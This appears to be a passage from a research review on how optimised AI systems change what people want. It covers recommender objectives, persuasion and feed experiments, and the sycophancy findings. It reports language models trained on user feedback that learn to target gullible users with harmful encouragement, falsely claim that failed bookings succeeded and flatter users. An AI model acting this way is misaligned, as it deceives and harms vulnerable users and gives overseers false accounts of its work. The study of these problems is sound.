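Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which users enjoy now but which makes them lose faith in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead shows it, while one that plans further ahead may get more reward by not showing it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But planning further ahead also makes other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll et al. consider deterministic cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone.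 They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if real-time reward per step can be higher in the long run after the change than without it. For instance, if converting someone lowers reward by 100 once and then raises it by 1 per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 100 steps.

The most cautious objective is ParetoUD, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose themselves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system must choose a UD policy that no other UD policy beats under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another. With Bob, only inaction qualifies, because the unconverted Bob rates three steps of inaction at 30, and showing him the content even once lowers this to −80.

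ParetoUD still permits influence that all the person's possible selves would accept, but such influence may be rare. It recommends the default action in four of the paper's five worked examples, and constrained real-time reward recommends it in all five.

### Why no formula settles the question

Caution can also prevent influence that many people would want. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can do both.

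The models arguably leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy content misleads Bob while exercise benefits Diana's health. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on the models being incomplete, but they argue that designers will seldom manage to include everything that matters ethically, especially as numerical rewards.

A defender of real-time reward could object that if the converted Bob's ratings are right, converting him really is best, and that an unconverted Bob who was horrified by a lifetime of conspiracy theories should have given it a lower rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that the two Bobs would then be voting strategically. If one could exaggerate his ratings to get his way, so could the other, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their ratings also assumes that a rating of 100 means the same before and after the conversion,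 which philosophers dispute.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. The examples are small, and the researchers chose the rewards and judged which influence is undesirable. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice or rule out a better objective. Better data wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the examples already assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change.

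The researchers also define influence more broadly than Farquhar and colleagues do. Under the broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. The recommender that shows angry posts therefore has an incentive to influence its user, even though the influence is only a side effect. The definition is useful to someone who cares about what happens to the user, but it requires a clear idea of inaction. When a recommender must show something, what counts as inaction is partly a matter of choice.

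### Targets other than preferences

If designers can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is acceptable, they need some other standard. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, and they say the standards in their own framework are choices that others could make differently. They want designers to evaluate the whole course of that development instead of single decisions, and they think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements.

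*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It attributes four claims to the usual approach: people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, rational agents should maximise expected utility, a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and a system that serves many should satisfy their combined preferences.

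The paper disputes the claim about how people act by pointing to the way AI researchers infer preferences from choices. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing *c* proportional to exp(β × E[U(*c*)]), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, someone with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, rising to 95% with β = 3. The model allows for random mistakes, but not for the systematic ones people also make. If someone regularly clicks on headlines and regrets it, a system using the model will infer that they like those headlines. The paper adds, citing a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that a system can't safely learn people's biases from behaviour alone. Even a system that favours simple explanations may be unable to rule out that someone is trying to get what they want least.

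Another criticism is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing those values. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Under such standards, the same change in preferences could be acceptable in one role but not in another. A mathematics tutor's role might include getting pupils to enjoy the subject, while a travel assistant's role might exclude making customers fonder of trains whose operators pay it a commission.

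Defenders of the usual approach can reply that a utility function can include standards of this kind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, including respect for norms, though perhaps only if the reward depends on the whole history and not just the current state. They accept that this may not be the best way to represent norms. The disagreement is then more about where a utility function's content should come from than about what it can express.

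Another reply is that role standards can bring the original problem back. Somebody has to judge whether a travel assistant has behaved well, and an assistant that learns to maximise favourable verdicts has a reason to influence the judges, perhaps by making them approve of whatever it does. It has less to gain from this if a rule forbids certain methods regardless of what anyone says afterwards. But people may disagree about which methods to forbid as much as they do about which preferences should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes many systems with separately negotiated standards, instead of one system that serves everybody's combined preferences, because it expects people to disagree. It presents its arguments as a research agenda, not as decisive.

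While system designers work on such standards, users can try to steer existing systems. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose impulsive clicks don't reflect what she really values, and an algorithm that maximises engagement. She can teach the algorithm what she values by giving up some enjoyment now. Suppose she loses 2 units of utility a day for 10 days and then gains 1 a day. Teaching the algorithm is worthwhile only if she looks more than 30 days ahead. In the model, every type of user has a threshold like this, and the algorithm in effect aligns users with shorter horizons to its objective.

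## Evidence that optimised systems change what people want

An algorithm that has access only to a user's clicks can't distinguish the ones that reflect what she values from the ones that don't. Researchers have a similar problem when they try to find out whether a system has changed someone's preferences. They can observe what people do and say before and after using the system, but a change in either can have several explanations.

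### What behaviour can show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π exactly tries to find a pair with *p*(R) = π. Every reward function is part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any preferences.

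The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation, the one that the shortest computer program can generate. But some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that the person wants nothing and follows π by rote, or that they want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. And if we reverse both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation, we get one that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour, in which the person wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

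A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, it may have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples rather than a proof. They infer that people can often agree about what someone wants only because they share assumptions about reasoning that they didn't get from observation.

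An appendix applies the result to manipulation. An AI system can leave a person alone, or it can intervene so that the person follows a policy that is best for some other reward function. Suppose a traveller takes the plane when left alone and the train after months of railway films. Three explanations fit both choices:

- The traveller chooses rationally throughout and now enjoys slow journeys.
- The traveller still wants to arrive quickly, but the films have overridden the reasoning that used to turn this wish into a choice.
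- The films have overridden that reasoning, but the traveller also happens to want what they now do.

A traveller who still wants speed and still chooses rationally would take the plane both times, so only that combination is ruled out. If the traveller no longer wants speed, their preferences have changed. If they still want speed, the change is in the planner, which includes everything between wanting something and doing it, such as habits and false beliefs.

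Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. Regret is the best value the system could have brought about minus the value it did bring about. With the traveller's earlier payoffs, showing the films has a regret of 2 by the original preferences and 0 by the new ones, so we have to decide what the traveller really wants before we can use the definition to identify an override. The definition also has no neutral starting point, since a system that could have made a confused person rational but didn't counts as overriding their reward function.

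A system that is unsure what someone wants can gain from such an override. Suppose the best outcome without intervention is worth 10. Intervening would lead to an outcome worth 9 under the person's likely reward function, but 200 under another that is easy to satisfy. If the system gives the second function a probability of only 1%, intervening has an expected value of 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, so the system intervenes.

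Evidence other than behaviour can help show what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want the money and have calculated that her opponent probably has worse cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. Her call is the same in both cases, but someone who could see how she reached her decision would know which she wanted. Seeing this in people would require knowing what their brain states represent. Experimenters mostly have to rely on asking people questions, testing how long a change lasts, and looking for what produced it.

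Whether systems can change what people want is a separate empirical question from whether optimisation leads them to do so because it helps them meet their objective. Even clear evidence of a preference change would answer only the first question. An experimenter who instructs a chatbot to persuade people can learn about the first but not the second.

### Persuasion by chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or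 a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems moved people about 13 points further towards the proposal than the control conversation did. The table shows how far human persuaders moved people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
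| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, choice of issues, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Much of the evidence suggests that these changes in attitude came from changes in belief. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one group of AI systems to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number fell to about 12, and these systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A person who supports a rent cap after reading 37 claims about rents may want the same things as before.

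This doesn't prove that only beliefs changed. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why making more claims is more persuasive, and people may simply treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The system had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so people may have given more because they learned that a pound does more than they thought. The amounts they gave don't show whether they also came to care more about children.

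Most of the effect was temporary. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policy proposals again. The AI systems' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

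A sceptic can reasonably conclude from this that a single conversation barely changes anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the conditions favoured persuasion, since they paid participants to concentrate for a quarter of an hour, which is hard to arrange in ordinary life. They also note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. However, the remaining 1.9 points make it unlikely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. People may also talk to the same chatbot every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

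### Social media feeds

Feeds reach people repeatedly, so they are a better test of gradual influence. In an early experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts.

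Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest an explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect.

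The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had switched to it began to follow such accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't make anyone unfollow an account, so an experiment that only turns it off may miss an effect from years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason for the difference. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

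It is hard to say how much of this was preference change. The users' ranking of political priorities also changed, but someone who now puts crime above health care may care more about safety, or may have read more posts about crime and concluded that there is more of it. Similarly, people may follow an account because their tastes have changed or because they have only just discovered it. The experiment found no effect on party identification or on feelings about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

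Feelings about parties did change in a larger and longer experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some people kept the platforms' own rankings. The others got one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted compassionate posts, demoted insults or added news from reliable sources. The outcome closest to a preference was affective polarisation, which combines how much more warmly people feel towards their own party with how comfortable they would be having friends in the other one.

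The alternative rankings reduced this measure by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Seven of the ten planned outcomes didn't change detectably, including empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news. An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which demoted hostile political posts on X for ten days, reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

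Stray and colleagues think the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted. They also consider the effect sustainable, since a platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely. But the final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so it doesn't show whether people would have kept their new feelings after the rankings ended.

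### Whether the change pays

These experiments show that a feed can influence people, and some of the measured outcomes may reflect changes in their preferences. They don't show that a platform's algorithm influences people because it gains from the result. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that just picked popular posts could have shown more posts by political activists and changed people's opinions as a side effect. To detect an incentive, an experimenter would have to find out whether the algorithm would choose different posts if posts had no effect on people's opinions.

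If making people less hostile always reduced the time they spent on a platform, a system that maximised time would have a reason to keep them hostile. Indirect evidence comes from Stray and colleagues' rankings, which reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. Any such incentive may therefore differ between platforms. These results also don't separate the effect of the posts from the effect of people's new feelings, because someone may leave sooner merely because that day's posts are dull.

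*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on rankings that both reward engagement and adapt to the individual. The combination increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This links the outcome to what the ranking rewards, but a ranking that rewards engagement can polarise people even if their polarisation does not increase engagement.

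Simulations can test for an incentive directly, because the experimenter decides how users respond. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021), an early example, uses causal influence diagrams to define user tampering. It then describes a recommender trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action. The recommender learned to shift simulated users' preferences for content. The recommenders that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used to test penalties on preference shifts did something similar. Both results depend on simulated users whose tastes change in a way the researchers specified. They show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and exploit such a pattern, but not that real people's tastes follow it.

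### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of the replies users liked and fewer of those they disliked, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process.

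In four kinds of conversation, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The table also shows what has to change in the user for the behaviour to earn a good rating.

| Conversation | What the model learned | What has to change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage desires the user already has, such as taking drugs | Nothing |
| Booking travel | To claim that a failed booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip | The user's beliefs or plans |
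| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that an undecided user goes ahead | The user's beliefs and choice |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with whatever the user thinks | Nothing |

None of these requires a change in preferences. In the therapy and political conversations, the model gets a good rating by telling users what they already want to hear. The advice conversations are structurally closest to preference manipulation, because the model's reply influences the user's choice, which then influences the rating. But this is partly because the simulation gave users who took the risky action, such as trying a cigarette, a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

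The experiment gives stronger evidence about how precisely optimisation finds the behaviour that is rewarded. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. When the researchers presented two users who differed only in these traits, the model treated them differently. It therefore produced harmful replies where they raised its score, not because of a general flaw that happened to affect vulnerable people.

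Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, even when it made up three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked somewhat better. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather. The trained models often scored normally on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

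All of this depends on simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. They consider this plausible because some people want validation, judge a conversation before its effects appear, or can't see what the chatbot did. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. This makes it more credible that a model would learn to exploit real people, although the evaluators acquired false beliefs rather than new preferences.

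The simulations also can't show a slow change of taste, because most of the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In theory, a system that plans further ahead should gain more from changing people, but Williams and colleagues didn't see significantly more harmful behaviour when they tried conversations of up to ten steps. They attribute this to unstable training and still expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve. Until someone successfully trains a system to plan over longer conversations, the theoretical prediction has little experimental support.

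### Where flattery comes from

Many people take sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as evidence that training on human approval teaches models to influence people. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. The stages were predicting ordinary text, then imitating written examples of good answers, then learning which of two answers people preferred. Yang and colleagues measured how often each version gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image.

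Most of the sycophancy appeared before the models were trained on human preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the larger later increases came from a further stage that rewarded answers whose correctness a program could check. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after this further stage.

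Other researchers give approval a larger role. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how a bias towards agreement in human feedback can grow as a model optimises more strongly for that feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 models in which training on preferences increased sycophancy. It also reports that one team found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but an attempt to replicate this with OpenAI's models failed.

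These findings conflict less with Williams and colleagues' than they seem to, because the models were trained differently. Yang and colleagues studied models that learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained their model on the reactions of the users it was talking to, which gave it many chances to discover what each kind of user would reward. A model can also learn to flatter by imitation and then flatter more because it is rewarded for doing so. Something like the second step may have happened in a released product. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering as a sign of what optimising for short-term approval does.

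Flattery could become preference manipulation if it made people want more of it. Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made people more dependent on the chatbots, more extreme in their attitudes and more confident. A user who comes to prefer a flattering chatbot to a frank friend will return more often, and a developer who trains the next model on return visits will then reward whatever produced that preference. But if the chatbot flatters only because it imitates flattering text, the user's new taste is a side effect. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to train one model on data from users whose tastes had shifted and another on data from users whose tastes had not, and see whether the first flatters more.
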